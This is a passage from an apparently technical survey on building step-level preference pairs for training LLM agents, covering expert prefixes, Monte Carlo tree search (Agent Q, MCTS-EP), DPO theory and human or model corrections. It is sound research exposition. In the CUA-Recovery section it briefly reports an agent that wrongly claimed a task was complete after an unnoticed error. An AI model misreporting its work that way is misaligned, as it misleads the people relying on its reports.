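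IPR lets the student act in such states, since the student's attempts continue after the first wrong step, but it samples no alternatives from them. The states appear only in rejected continuations, so the loss also discourages any sensible attempt to recover.

Further rounds do not help with this. They refresh the student's proposals, but the updated student still starts from the same expert prefixes.

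*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates a classic result from imitation learning theory that error can grow with the square of the task's length when training covers only the expert's states, but grows linearly when training covers the states the student visits. Suppose a student errs at 2% of the expert's states and, in the worst case, never takes a correct step after its first error. On average, it takes 0.3 wrong steps in a five-step task and about 19 in a fifty-step task. A student that recovers immediately from each error would take 0.1 and 1. The argument depends only on which states the training data contains, so it also applies to preference pairs on expert prefixes.

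Students drift from the expert's path, though they do better than the worst case. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured this drift on ten software-repair problems in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. Their two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had been trained on trajectories from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers sampled 50 rollouts from each model, converted the history at every turn into a vector representing its content, and computed the distance between the student's histories and the expert's.

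The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising slowly. The distance between different samples of the expert's own attempts stayed low throughout. Vector distance also reflects harmless differences in style, so it does not measure how many of the new states the students handled badly. Still, the results suggest that expert prefixes are a reasonable approximation for a five-turn shopping task but a poor one for a forty-turn repair.

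Some methods partly address this problem using only the expert's recordings. *UI-S1* (2025), which trains agents for graphical interfaces with reinforcement learning, keeps the student's own reasoning and actions in the history. It takes the next screen from the recording as long as the student's action matches the expert's. The student thus learns to continue from its own wording, which removes part of the drift, but the recording has no next screen once the student's action differs from the expert's.

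Chen and Yuille insert artificial mistakes instead. In one of their examples, the expert looks up a customer and then retrieves the customer's order. The altered history adds a wrong call to a product tool between these two steps, followed by an error message. Retrieving the order remains the chosen step, now with a short remark that the previous call failed. This gives the student some practice in continuing after an error.

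The inserted mistake is random, though, rather than one the student tends to make. It also has to be harmless. The expert's next step is still correct only because the failed lookup changed nothing in the database. If the agent had cancelled the wrong order, it would need a different next step, which the expert's recording does not contain.

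## Taking pairs from a search tree

A search tree supplies both steps of a pair from the student's own attempts, so it needs no expert trajectory. It also reaches states an expert would never enter, such as the product page after a click on "black". Each node is a state, and each branch out of it is a step the student proposed there. Two branches from the same node, called *siblings*, share a prefix, so any two siblings with clearly different values can form a preference pair.

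Trying every proposal at every state would take too long, since three proposals per state over ten steps give 59,049 trajectories. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead spends most of its attempts on the steps that have worked best so far.

### The four phases

Each iteration of the search consists of four phases:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root, which is the beginning of the task, and follows the most promising step at each node until it reaches the edge of the tree.
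2. **Expansion.** The student proposes several next steps there, and the program adds them as new branches.
3. **Simulation.** The student carries on to the end of the task and receives a final reward $R$.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program updates the value of every step on the path back to the root.

To choose the most promising step, Agent Q uses a version of the UCB1 rule (for "upper confidence bound"):

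$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(h,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{1 + N(h,a)}} \,\right]$$

$Q(h,a)$ is the average final reward of the attempts that took step $a$ in state $h$. $N(h)$ counts the visits to the state and $N(h,a)$ the visits to the step. The first term favours steps with good results and the second favours steps with few visits, with the constant $c$ setting the balance. Backpropagation keeps $Q$ as a running average:

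$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow \frac{Q(h,a)\,N(h,a) + R}{N(h,a)+1}, \qquad N(h,a) \leftarrow N(h,a) + 1.$$

### A small tree by hand

Suppose the student proposes three searches from the shopping task: "waterproof sneakers soft sole" and "rain shoes puffy sole", which are equally good, and "black and blue sneakers", which misses the right pair. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and the student sometimes picks the wrong colour later, so even a good search often ends in failure. With $c = 1$, and with each search tried once before the formula takes over, eight rollouts could go like this:

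| Rollout | Score of "waterproof" | Score of "rain shoes" | Score of "black and blue" | Search tried | Reward | New value of that search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | "waterproof" | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | – | "rain shoes" | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | – | – | – | "black and blue" | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 0.74 | "rain shoes" | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.83 | "rain shoes" | 1 | 0.67 |
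| 6 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.90 | "rain shoes" | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.95 | "rain shoes" | 1 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.99 | "rain shoes" | 1 | 0.67 |

Before rollout 5, for example, "rain shoes" had an average of 0.5 over two of the four visits so far, so its score was $0.5 + \sqrt{\ln 4 / 3} = 1.18$.

The final values are 0 for "waterproof", 0.67 for "rain shoes" and 0 for "black and blue". If a pair needs a gap of more than 0.3, two pairs qualify, with "rain shoes" preferred in both. The preference over "black and blue" is correct, but the preference over "waterproof" is wrong, because the two searches are equally good and "waterproof" was unlucky in its only attempt. The tree search would correct this eventually, but if "rain shoes" keeps its average, "waterproof" won't get a second attempt until around the fourteenth rollout.

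### Agent Q

In Agent Q, a step consists of the model's reasoning, a browser command and a short explanation of the command. The first step also includes a plan. Putta and colleagues build pairs from such steps as follows:

1. At each new page, the current model proposes $K$ steps.
2. A critic ranks them. The critic is a frozen copy of the same base model, which the program asks for the most useful step, then for the most useful of the rest, and so on until the ranking is complete.
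3. The ranking guides the first choice of a step, and UCB1 guides later ones. The browser executes the chosen step, the current model finishes the task, and the program updates the values on the path.
4. After the search, every step receives a combined value $Q = \alpha\,\tilde{Q} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}$, where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average reward from the rollouts and $\hat{Q}$ is a value based on the critic's ranking.
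5. At each node, the program compares every two siblings. They become a pair if the search explored both and their combined values differ by more than a threshold.
6. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, and the next round searches with the updated model.

Each pair thus consists of two single steps from the same node. Some later summaries describe Agent Q's pairs as whole trajectories, perhaps because the paper also trains a baseline on successful and failed trajectories.

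Putta and colleagues add the critic because a reward at the end of a long task gives the search little guidance. Its effect on the pairs can be large. They do not specify $K$, $\alpha$, the threshold or how a rank becomes a value, so suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that the three ranks count as 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Search | Rollout value | Sound critic | Combined | Poor critic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
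| "waterproof" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| "rain shoes" | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| "black and blue" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

With the same threshold of 0.3, the sound critic removes the mistaken pair and adds a correct one, so both good searches are now preferred to "black and blue". With the poor critic, "waterproof" is the rejected step in both pairs, and in one of them the preferred step is a search that misses the product. A poor critic is a real concern because a critic built on the student's base model may share the student's misconceptions. On OpenTable, the critic raised success after training from 75.2% to 81.7%.

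The rule that the search must have explored both steps also excludes untried steps, which could otherwise become rejected steps without ever having failed. Agent Q starts every value at zero, so an untried step has the same value as one that always fails. Textbook UCB1 gives an untried step an infinite score, so the search soon tries it, but the extra 1 in Agent Q's formula makes that score finite. With $c = 1$, a step that succeeds every time would get the first nine rollouts before the search tried any sibling.

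The rollout reward on OpenTable is also a model's judgment. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, uses the final screenshot and the list of actions to check the date and time, party size, customer details and whether the agent completed the reservation.

### Does the theorem cover the algorithm?

Putta and colleagues justify the procedure with a theorem that they adapt from Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. It assumes random labels, with step $a_w$ beating step $a_l$ with probability

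$$p(a_w \succ a_l \mid h) = \sigma\big(Q(h,a_w) - Q(h,a_l)\big).$$

If DPO then reaches the minimum of its loss, the trained policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\,\exp\big(Q(h,a)/\beta\big).$$

The proof reuses the argument behind DPO, with the step value in place of the reward. DPO recovers the best policy for a reward if the probability that one response is preferred to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model).

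Agent Q's algorithm labels pairs differently. Above the threshold, the step with the higher value always wins, and below it there is no pair. Take two steps that start with a probability of 50% each, with $\beta = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.3:

| Gap in value | Labels for the better step, theorem | Its final probability, theorem | Labels for the better step, algorithm | Its final probability, algorithm |
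|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | no pair | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 69% | 100% | approaches 100% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 88% | 100% | approaches 100% |

In the theorem, the worse step sometimes wins, and how often depends on the size of the gap. Fixed labels discard this information, so a gap of 0.4 produces the same data as a gap of 1.0. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that in DPO, a response that always wins implies an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the losing response a probability of zero. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to that solution but does not change it.

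Real training stops long before then, so the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far a rejected step's probability falls. In the theorem, the step's value and $\beta$ determine this. Similar states with opposite labels also limit how far the policy moves, but that limit depends on how often the search mislabels a pair, not on how much worse the rejected step is. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect fixed-label training to move the model in the right direction, but it doesn't guarantee where the model ends up.

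The mismatch is easy to repair. A developer can draw the labels at random as the theorem requires, or weight both possible labels in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \epsilon\,\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the worse step wins. With $\epsilon = \sigma(-\text{gap})$, the loss is lowest when $m$ equals the gap in value, just as in the theorem.

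Xie and colleagues use this loss in their work on mathematics, but set $\epsilon = N_l/(N_w+N_l)$, where $N_w$ and $N_l$ are the visits to the chosen and the rejected step. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, $m = \ln(N_w/N_l)$, which is 1.79 for six visits against one. However, if both steps have equally many visits, the best margin is zero whatever their values, and if the rejected step has more visits, the preference reverses. The rejected step can get as many visits or more because the selection formula also favours steps to which the model assigns high probability.

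### Whose values are they?

Putta and colleagues point out that their result leads to the optimal policy if the preferences come from the optimal value function or an approximation of it. The values in the tree instead reflect how well the current model does when guided by the search. Suppose that opening the product description is the right step for a careful shopper, but the model tends to get lost afterwards and succeeds only 30% of the time. If it clicks a colour immediately, it succeeds 50% of the time. Training on this pair teaches the model to skip the description, which is the better choice given its current ability. Once the model has learned to find its way back, the pair is out of date, which is a reason to rebuild the tree after each round of training.

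Setlur and colleagues treat the policy that finishes the task as a design choice. In most of their experiments, which are on mathematics, they value a step by the best of five completions. A step from which 30% of completions succeed then has a value of 0.83, and one from which 60% succeed has a value of 0.99. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.16, so a pair could pass a threshold of 0.2 under ordinary rollouts but fail it under best-of-five.

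Within a tree, this policy can differ even between siblings. If a step has many visits, UCB1 has directed some of them to better continuations, which raise the step's average. A sibling with one visit is scored only on the student's unguided attempt. Comparing the two averages therefore favours the step that the search already visits more.

### Training a separate scorer

*Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pairs to train a second, smaller model that scores steps, instead of training the agent itself. At each turn, the agent samples five candidate steps and executes the one with the highest log ratio $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the scorer. This also works with commercial models whose weights are not available for training.

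Their search runs for at most 30 iterations with five proposals per node, and stops as soon as an attempt earns full reward. The trajectory with the highest reward then supplies the chosen step at each depth, and the sibling with the lowest value supplies the rejected one. There is no threshold. The scorer has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from searches by Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion. The table gives average rewards on 100 test tasks per benchmark:

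| Agent | WebShop | WebShop with scorer | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The scorer thus helped agents that were not used in the search, though less than it helped Phi-3-mini. On held-out pairs, it scored the right step higher 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% on HotpotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower figure to HotpotQA's all-or-nothing reward and to stopping the search at the first success. With both, the search gathers little information about sibling steps.

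They also trained a scorer on pairs of whole trajectories. With five candidates per turn, Phi-3-mini reached 0.50 on WebShop with that scorer and 0.61 with the step-level one. The agent and the number of candidates were the same, so this is good evidence that the tree contains useful information about single steps. It is weaker evidence about training an agent directly, since a scorer that judges single steps naturally benefits from training on them.

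### MCTS-EP: searching again after each round

*MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to household tasks in ALFWorld, both in text and with camera images, and to WebShop. In each round, the current model searches, then trains with SFT on the successful trajectories it found, and then with DPO on pairs of siblings. The selection formula multiplies the exploration bonus by the model's own probability for the step, and a critic decides whether a node is worth expanding. Two siblings form a pair if their values differ at all. One ALFWorld task took four minutes on two A100 GPUs and gave 87 trajectories for SFT and 28 preference pairs.

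The trained agents completed 92% of the ALFWorld tasks in text and 87% with images, and earned an average reward of 0.81 on WebShop. Xu and colleagues compare this with 0.72 for IPR, but the IPR figure comes from an older version of the base model, so the difference is not purely due to the search. Removing stages from their own method is more informative:

| Training | ALFWorld with images | Average steps | WebShop reward |
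|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87% | 9.9 | 0.81 |
| Without DPO | 87% | 11.8 | 0.68 |
| Without SFT on the search's successes | 53% | – | 0.61 |

On WebShop, the pairs raised the average reward substantially, by 0.13. In ALFWorld they made the agent faster but did not increase its success rate, probably because of the discount factor in the value update. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a success five steps later is worth 0.59 and one eight steps later is worth 0.43. Two steps that both lead to success can then form a pair in which the quicker one is chosen. Agent Q sets its discount factor to 1, so two steps that always succeed have the same rollout value.

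MCTS is slow because each selection has to wait for the results of earlier rollouts. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this waiting in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They run several complete attempts in parallel and then branch from randomly chosen steps. A branch starts halfway through an attempt on average, so it takes about half as much compute as a full attempt. Running two attempts and branching twice from each gives six complete trajectories for about the compute of four full attempts.

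They train with reinforcement learning on the differences between branches, and show that for a winning and a losing continuation the gradient differs from that of step-level DPO only in its weight, not its direction. In their simplified setting, without a reference policy, the reinforcement-learning weight is $p_w\,p_l$, the product of the two continuations' probabilities. If the winning continuation has a probability of 5%, this weight is 0.05, while the DPO weight with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.57. DPO on stored pairs can therefore learn much more from a rare success, once the search has found one.

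### Uneven visits

UCB1 finds good steps by giving fewer rollouts to the others, so the chosen step in a pair tends to have many rollouts and the rejected step few. This imbalance adds a systematic error to the ordinary noise of rollouts, as *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) showed for sampling procedures of this kind. A step with a lucky start gets more rollouts, which correct its average, while a step with an unlucky start gets few more, so its average stays low.

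For example, two steps might each succeed half the time. The program tries each once, then gives a third attempt to the one that did better, choosing at random if they tie. The expected value of each step's observed success rate is then 0.44, although its true rate is 0.50.

*A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data* (2025) conjectures, with support from simulations, that after $T$ rounds of UCB1 with two options, the worse option's average is too low by order $1/\log T$. The better option's error is only of order $\log T / T$. The gap is therefore too large on average, and more pairs pass the threshold than should. Agent Q's rule that the search must have explored both steps does not prevent this, because one visit satisfies it. A better rule would require several fresh rollouts from both candidates before labelling them, which takes more attempts.

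### Siblings that repeat each other

A language model often proposes the same step several times in different words, whereas a chess program's moves are all distinct. Search methods for mathematical reasoning treat this repetition mainly as wasted effort. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.5 between the similarity of continuations and the number of distinct answers on school mathematics problems.

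Duplicates do further harm in preference pairs, because two equivalent siblings can end up on opposite sides of a pair, like the two good searches in the small tree. They also multiply pairs when the program compares every two siblings, so three wordings of one good step next to one bad step give three pairs for a single decision. In Agent Q, two steps with the same click but different reasoning count as separate siblings, so pairing them teaches the student to prefer one piece of reasoning, even if the two attempts differed only by chance.

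Several methods merge or remove duplicates. *EquivPruner* (2025) trains a small model to recognise equivalent siblings and keeps one from each group. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) groups siblings by the similarity of their vector representations and merges each group into one node. In the small tree, merging the two good searches gives one step with seven visits and a value of 0.57, which removes the mistaken pair. For web agents, applying Agentic-DPO's equivalence check to the browser commands would catch many duplicates without an extra model.

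### The student as the source of both steps

Every rejected step in these trees is something the model would actually do, and the chosen step comes from the same model. The two steps are therefore less likely to differ in style than an expert's step and a student's.

Xie and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep sampling from the latest model. If the model being trained often gives a wrong answer that a fixed source of pairs almost never gives, that answer will probably never appear as a rejected response, and training can reach zero loss without removing it. If each round instead samples from the latest model and trains to zero loss, the model gives only the correct answer after enough rounds. Their experiments partly support this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy was 76.4% with new pairs in each round and 70.8% with pairs from the initial model. On MATH, a set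 of competition problems, it was 32.2% with new pairs and 31.9% with pairs from the initial model.

However, the search can only choose among the student's proposals. On WebShop, Putta and colleagues found that their agent, after training on whole trajectories, nearly always chose from the first page of results and seldom clicked "Next". If a student proposes "Next" 2% of the time, five proposals include it at only about 10% of nodes, and the search cannot try it at the others. Xie and colleagues added steps from reference solutions on tasks where the initial model did poorly, but this again requires some dependence on an expert.

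The tree also contains fewer comparisons after a mistake than one would expect from its size, because UCB1 selects failing branches less often. In the small tree, only one of the eight attempts passed through "black and blue sneakers", so the search could barely compare ways of recovering from that mistake.

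## Correcting the agent's own mistakes

If the student never proposes a good step, an expert, either a person or a stronger model, has to supply one. The student acts first, and the expert then reviews the attempt and writes the chosen step. The prefix and the rejected step come from the student. Unlike methods that follow an expert's path, correction builds pairs from situations the student itself reaches, including those it reaches only by making mistakes.

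### Two pairs from one mistake

Suppose the student opens the right sneakers, clicks "black" and then clicks "Buy". The expert can write a better step in two places:

| | Before the mistake | After the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | request, search, product page | the same, plus the click on "black" and the page that followed |
| Rejected step | "black" | "Buy" |
| Chosen step | "black and blue" | "black and blue", with reasoning that notes the wrong colour |
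| Lesson | avoid the mistake | notice the mistake and repair it |

The chosen click is the same in both pairs, but a model trained only on the first has never practised what to do after selecting the wrong colour. The second pair includes the mistaken click in the prompt, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

Some mistakes can't be undone. Once the student has clicked "Buy", no later step can fix the order, and *Lost in Recovery* describes similar states in computer use from which an agent can no longer complete its task. In such cases, the pair before the mistake can still teach the agent to avoid it, but a pair after the mistake can only teach the agent to stop and report the problem.

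The agent can't foresee other mistakes, such as opening drawer 2 when the mug is in drawer 1. A pair that branches before this mistake would reward a lucky guess. The useful pair branches after the agent has opened drawer 2, when opening drawer 1 is better than opening drawer 2 again.

### UI-TARS: people write the corrections

Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, made both kinds of pair for an agent that operates computers and phones from screenshots alone. They collected the student's mistakes in rounds:

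1. The current model attempts tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs. People and models write the instructions.
2. Rules remove attempts with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that change nothing. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, scores the rest, and low-scoring attempts drop out.
3. Annotators inspect some of the remaining attempts, find the step where an error occurs, and keep only the part before it. The model trains on the filtered attempts and starts the next round.

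Annotators find a wrong or suboptimal step in one of the model's attempts and write the reasoning and action that should have replaced it. They then leave the mistake in place and write the next step, in which the agent must acknowledge the mistake in its reasoning and take an action to make up for it. In one example, the agent wants to bookmark a web page but clicks the close button. The first correction would be to click the bookmark button, and the second is to reopen the page so the agent can try again.

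SFT first trains the model on both corrections, with the loss computed only on the corrected steps so that the model does not imitate its own errors. DPO then adds the rejected steps and applies the ordinary loss to single steps. The prompt is the instruction and the history so far, and the reference policy is the final SFT model. Qin and colleagues define the loss over the pairs at the mistake itself, although they also describe the recovery pairs as DPO data.

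The annotators write the reasoning for corrected steps themselves. Ordinary demonstrations contain only actions, so a vision-language model generates the missing reasoning. Qin and colleagues first gave the model the correct action to explain, but found that such explanations can match an action superficially without giving a reason that would lead to it. They therefore also sampled reasoning and actions together from an early version of UI-TARS, without giving it the correct action, and kept the reasoning that led to that action.

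An annotator who decides on the right click and then writes a justification could make the same mistake as the explaining model. Sampling from the student could help here too, and would make the two steps in the pair differ less in authorship. But the student has just failed in these states, so it may rarely take the right action. If it does so 10% of the time, 16 samples include that action in 81% of cases. At 1%, they include it in only 15%.

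Qin and colleagues compared the models before and after DPO on OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, with at most 15 steps per task:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 17.7% | 18.7% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 18.8% | 22.7% |

Each score is an average of three runs. If the runs are independent, chance differences between them add a standard error of at most about 1.7 points to each comparison. The smaller model's one-point gain is less than this error, while the larger model's 3.9-point gain is more than twice the error. Another training run could still give a different result.

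The comparison also starts from models already trained on corrections with SFT, so the gain is what the DPO phase added. The comparison doesn't show whether that gain came from the rejected steps or from more training on corrections. Qin and colleagues tested both versions only on OSWorld, which they say benefits most from the DPO phase, so the gain may be smaller on other benchmarks.

### Replacing the annotator with a model

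*GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) automates both corrections for a phone agent. A general model finds the first wrong step in a failed attempt and writes the reasoning for a replacement step and a recovery step. The phone agent then converts each into an exact tap or swipe. If the recovery step is to press "back", *GUI-Reflection* also adds an example in which the agent returns to the earlier screen, recalls its mistake and tries something else.

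They also make recovery examples from successful recordings by changing the goal. In the shopping task, one could keep a recording in which the expert clicks "black and blue" but change the request to plain black sneakers. The click is now a mistake, and the recording already contains the page that follows it, so this needs no new interaction with the store.

On the harder tasks in the test environment, the agent succeeded 14.6% of the time without this data, 23.6% with recovery examples from the recordings, and 34.7% when corrections of its own failures were also added. The first increase comes from recovery examples alone, but the second combines the effects of learning to recover and learning from the agent's own failures. The agent was fine-tuned on correct steps, so these results support the value of corrections but don't show whether adding rejected steps would help.

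*EvoCUA* (2026) uses DPO for both lessons. It compares a failed attempt with a successful one and treats the first step where they differ, in equivalent states, as the error. The chosen step comes from the successful attempt, or from a general model if the successful attempt has no matching step. In the state after the error, the rejected step is the one the agent took when it carried on blindly, and the chosen step is a written reflection that describes the unexpected screen and plans a remedy.

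The first difference between a failed attempt and a successful one is not always the error. If the student searches for "rain shoes puffy sole" and later clicks the wrong colour, while the successful attempt began with "waterproof sneakers soft sole", this rule marks the search as the error and trains the student to treat it as a mistake, even though it worked.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) also builds pairs where a failed and a successful attempt take different actions, but it takes the chosen step from the agent's own successes. This method needs no stronger model, but the agent must have succeeded at least once in a comparable state.

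### Letting the expert take over

An expert can also finish the attempt instead of correcting one step. Lauffer and colleagues call this an on-policy expert correction. The student starts a software repair, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The program converts the history to the expert's format without indicating that another model wrote it. In one attempt, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

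They kept only attempts that passed all the software tests, and trained the student with SFT on the expert's turns. The student's turns were included as context but excluded from the loss. They also removed attempts that repeated the same action three times in a row or had at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

The larger student had 32 billion parameters, and its expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it scored as follows:

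| Additional training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert trajectories | 36.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 961 full expert trajectories | 39.0% |
| 961 takeovers and 2,000 full expert trajectories | 40.0% |

The student trained on the mixture of 1,922 trajectories solved 15 more problems than the one trained on 3,000 from the expert alone, which is reasonably good evidence that the student benefits from seeing the expert act in its own states. Training details mattered just as much. When the loss included the student's turns, the score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, even though every attempt in the data had passed the tests. Without the filter, the score was 36.4%, although the filter removed fewer than 4% of attempts.

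Lauffer and colleagues also compared takeovers at different times, using equal amounts of data. Takeovers in turns 0–6 gave 31.0%, those in turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and those in turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. This fits the idea that the student has more to learn from later states, but the highest and lowest results differ by only eight problems.

The takeovers contain no rejected steps. To turn them into preference pairs, a developer would need to:

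1. save the environment at the moment of the takeover;
2. let the student continue from there as well, preferably several times;
3. run the tests on both continuations, and keep the pair only if the expert's succeeds and the student's usually fails;
4. put the expert's steps into the student's format;
5. decide how much of each continuation the loss should cover.

The second and third items are necessary because the takeover comes at a random time. The student may have been about to take a good step, and labelling it as rejected would repeat the problem of treating every departure from the expert as an error. The pair also teaches the student to avoid a mistake if the expert takes over before it, but to recover from the mistake if the expert takes over afterwards. Random takeovers produce a mix of both kinds of pair, unlabelled.

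### Testing whether a correction repairs the outcome

Finding the faulty step by reading a log is difficult. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which the best models identified the right step only 14.2% of the time. *CausalFlow* instead has a language model propose three small corrections for every step of a failed attempt except the last. The program inserts each correction, repeats everything after it, and checks the outcome. If any of the three turns failure into success, the method marks the step as responsible. It then pairs the original step with the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

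This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed attempts, or 42.7%:

| Benchmark | Failed attempts repaired |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.4% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 41.2% |
| SealQA Hard (questions that need web searches) | 21.9% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web research) | 44.5% |

The method does not test all of these repairs against a real outcome. For programs, it runs the code. For the two web benchmarks, a language model predicts whether the edited attempt would succeed. For GSM8K, the descriptions of this check conflict. In a manual check of 30 repairs on each web benchmark, 90.9% were correct on SealQA Hard and 86.2% on MedBrowseComp.

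A more serious problem is that the model proposing corrections is given the right answer. It is instructed not to use the answer directly, but removing the answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 percentage points, from 21.9%. The rate fell by six points on MedBrowseComp and did not fall on the other two benchmarks. On web research, some "corrected" steps therefore probably contain information that the agent could not have known yet. Training on them would reward guessing, as in the drawer example.

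The test can also misidentify a sound step as the mistake if the agent resamples its later steps. Suppose the student searched well but then clicked the wrong colour, "black", and it picks the right colour half the time. If an equally good search replaces the original and the later steps are resampled, the agent succeeds half the time. With three proposals, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeds and the method marks the original search as responsible.

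The remedy is to repeat the attempt as often from the original step as from the replacement, and to require the replacement to do clearly better. IPR already does this with rollouts from both steps. Bonagiri and colleagues measured repairs but left training on the pairs to future work.

### Mistakes that stay hidden

Both *UI-TARS* and *EvoCUA* train the agent to recover at the step right after its mistake, but the agent often has no visible sign of trouble by then. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failures by six agents on long computer tasks and found that errors surfaced a median of 17 steps after the step that caused them. Of the 602 errors that became visible, 60% did so only at the final step. In one case, an agent failed to open a customer's order history at step 3 and carried on until step 43, when it wrongly reported that the task was complete.

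They define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which the task would still have been solvable. To find it, they compare the attempt with a reference record of the correct value at every step, and human annotators check the root causes for the test set. They then restore the environment to points up to 25 steps after the root cause and let an agent continue without warning it of the error. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of its own errors at any of these points, or completed more than 25.5% of the tasks in three tries.

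One of the six models tested was EvoCUA-32B, whose training method includes recovery pairs. It detected 22–33% of its errors and completed at most 6.4% of the tasks. The test did not include a version of the model trained without recovery pairs, so the pairs may still have helped.

Averaged over the six agents, only 15.6% of runs that recognised the error succeeded, compared with 12.2% of those that did not. A chosen step that merely admits a mistake may therefore teach the student to admit errors without fixing them. It is safer to carry out the recovery and check the result.

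Hu and colleagues do this for their training data. A model continues from the faulty state with a hint about the earlier error, and the hints become more specific if it fails. They keep the first continuation that completes the task, remove the hint, and fine-tune a model on 8,577 such recoveries. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on an equal amount of text from successful attempts. Both copies took over the original model's failures. They also attempted, from a clean start, the shorter source tasks from which Hu and colleagues had built the long ones:

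| Fine-tuning data | Original model's errors noticed | Source tasks solved in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Successful attempts | 23.6% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 24.5% |

The control makes this strong evidence that recovery examples teach something that successful attempts do not. Even after training on recoveries, the model completed none of the original model's failed tasks when it took control 20 or more steps after the error. The method uses only SFT, but its data would be easy to convert to preference pairs. The chosen continuation would be the verified recovery, and the rejected one would be the agent's original continuation from the same state, which led to failure.

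The source of the mistakes also matters. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 100,000 steps of human demonstrations and varied a tenth of the data. Success on OSWorld was 15.3% without recovery steps, 16.1% with recoveries from human mistakes, and 18.8% with recoveries from agents' mistakes. Those agents were not the model being trained, so the result does not show that a model learns best from its own errors.

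Too much recovery data lowered success. In a related experiment with the same total amount of data, success peaked at 21.4% when recovery steps made up 10% of it. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery steps. Bu and colleagues also saw their trained agents sometimes reflect too much and waste steps, plausibly because they had learned to look for mistakes that were not there.

### What an annotator can judge

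These delays make mistakes hard for a human to annotate. An annotator who reads only the first few steps will miss errors that surface at the end, but one who reads the whole attempt knows how it ended, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. That annotator may reject the sensible choice of drawer 2, or may write "I selected the wrong file" before anything on the screen or in the history reveals it, which teaches the student to announce errors without evidence.

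Qin and colleagues do not say whether their annotators knew the outcome, so the UI-TARS scores can't be used to measure how much such knowledge affected the pairs. Measuring that would require comparing labels from annotators with and without that knowledge.

A developer can reduce the problem by dividing the work between two annotators. One reads the full attempt, locates the mistake and writes the correction. The other sees only the prefix and the two steps, in random order, and picks the better step. If the second annotator cannot tell which step is better, the pair probably depends on information that the student will not have either.

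This would also catch many cases where the student's step was acceptable. When several steps are acceptable, annotators' disagreement about the correction matters less than their disagreement about the error. If three replacements are equally good and two annotators each choose one at random, they will agree a third of the time, although both are always right. If they disagree about whether the student's step was wrong, training on the preference pair may penalize a good step. Qin and colleagues report no agreement rate for either the errors or the corrections in their description of the UI-TARS annotation.

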